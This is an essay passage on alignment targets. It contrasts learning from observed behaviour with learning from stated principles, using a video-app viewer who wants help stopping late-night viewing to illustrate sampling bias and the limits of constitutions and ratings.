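A system that learns from behaviour can fail even when people choose well, because the behaviour it has on record may not represent the people it serves. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) distinguish *empirical* alignment, whose target is observed human behaviour, from *prescriptive* alignment, whose target comes from principles set out in advance. They argue against training a model on empirical targets before release, because several kinds of bias do not shrink as the data grow.

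Suppose 40 percent of a video app's viewers want help stopping, but they are half as likely as the others to let the app record them. They make up 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25 percent, of the recorded viewers. With 1,000 records, the company would estimate their share at 25 percent, give or take 3 points. With a million records, the margin would fall below 0.1 points, but the estimate would still be 15 points too low.

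Missing variables have a similar effect. If the app doesn't record who has small children, it may attribute late viewing to age and treat all 35-year-olds alike. Developers also introduce bias when they use the same observations to choose a target and to train the model to meet it, because the result will look better than it is.

The sampling problem is serious for a company that trains one model on many users. It is less serious for an assistant that learns about a viewer from that viewer's own record, because the assistant does not have to generalise to other people, although its data still cover only what the viewer does on a screen. Rodemann and colleagues are also more favourable to adjusting a model on new data after release, when the adjustment is easier to separate from the original model. They worry that empirical alignment will keep AI from discovering things that people do not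 find useful, but this concern matters more for scientific research than for helping a viewer with their bedtime.

They argue for principles over behaviour of any kind, including the ratings used in RLHF, which they also count as empirical. They reason that people are better at stating rational rules than at following them. This is plausible for rules of consistency, but a viewer cannot use such rules to decide whether to give up the late videos or the plan to stop early.

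### Whether the alternatives avoid interpretation

A strong reply to these criticisms is that every alternative to learning from behaviour also begins with something people do. A rater clicks on an answer, an author writes a principle, a parent negotiates a rule, and a participant talks to an interviewer. Even a prediction of people's idealised wants has to start from actual people. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to all of these acts, since speaking and writing are behaviour too. For example, if a rater prefers flattery, the developer has to decide whether flattery is good for people or the rater was misled by it.

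The constitution experiments support the reply. The advice was based on the same constitution with or without the final rewrite, but the model misbehaved far more often when the rewrite was missing. What the model learned therefore depended on both the constitution's text and how carefully Claude had applied it to each example.

The reply therefore refutes the claim that ratings or principles give direct access to human values, but it does not show that all human acts are equally informative. The principle "Help people keep the limits they set" addresses what to do when a person's plan and impulse conflict, whereas a record of the person's hour of viewing contains only the outcome of that conflict. To use the principle, an assistant has to assume that the people who wrote it meant what they wrote. People make the same assumption in conversation, and they can check it by asking. To treat that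 hour of viewing as what the viewer wants, the assistant has to assume that the viewer was not making a mistake, which is the point in dispute.

Behaviour has a different advantage in that it comes from the person whose interests are at stake. Raters and constitution writers judge what would be good for strangers, and a 20,000-word constitution contains nothing about this viewer's children. But a person can also write, answer questions and correct a profile, as Tempo's users did. Those words come from the person too, so this advantage gives an assistant that respects personal sovereignty no reason to prefer someone's clicks to their words.

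The approaches can also complement each other. A system that learns from behaviour needs normative assumptions, and developers can state these in a constitution or a role norm, where people can read and dispute them. For example, an assistant could follow a role norm against blocking an app unless the user has asked it to, and learn from the viewer's record that they ignore reminders but keep to limits. It would then offer to set a limit. The viewer might later insist that watching the late videos was not a mistake, even though the constitution implied that it was. The developer would need to decide in advance whether the viewer's judgement or the constitution prevails in such cases.
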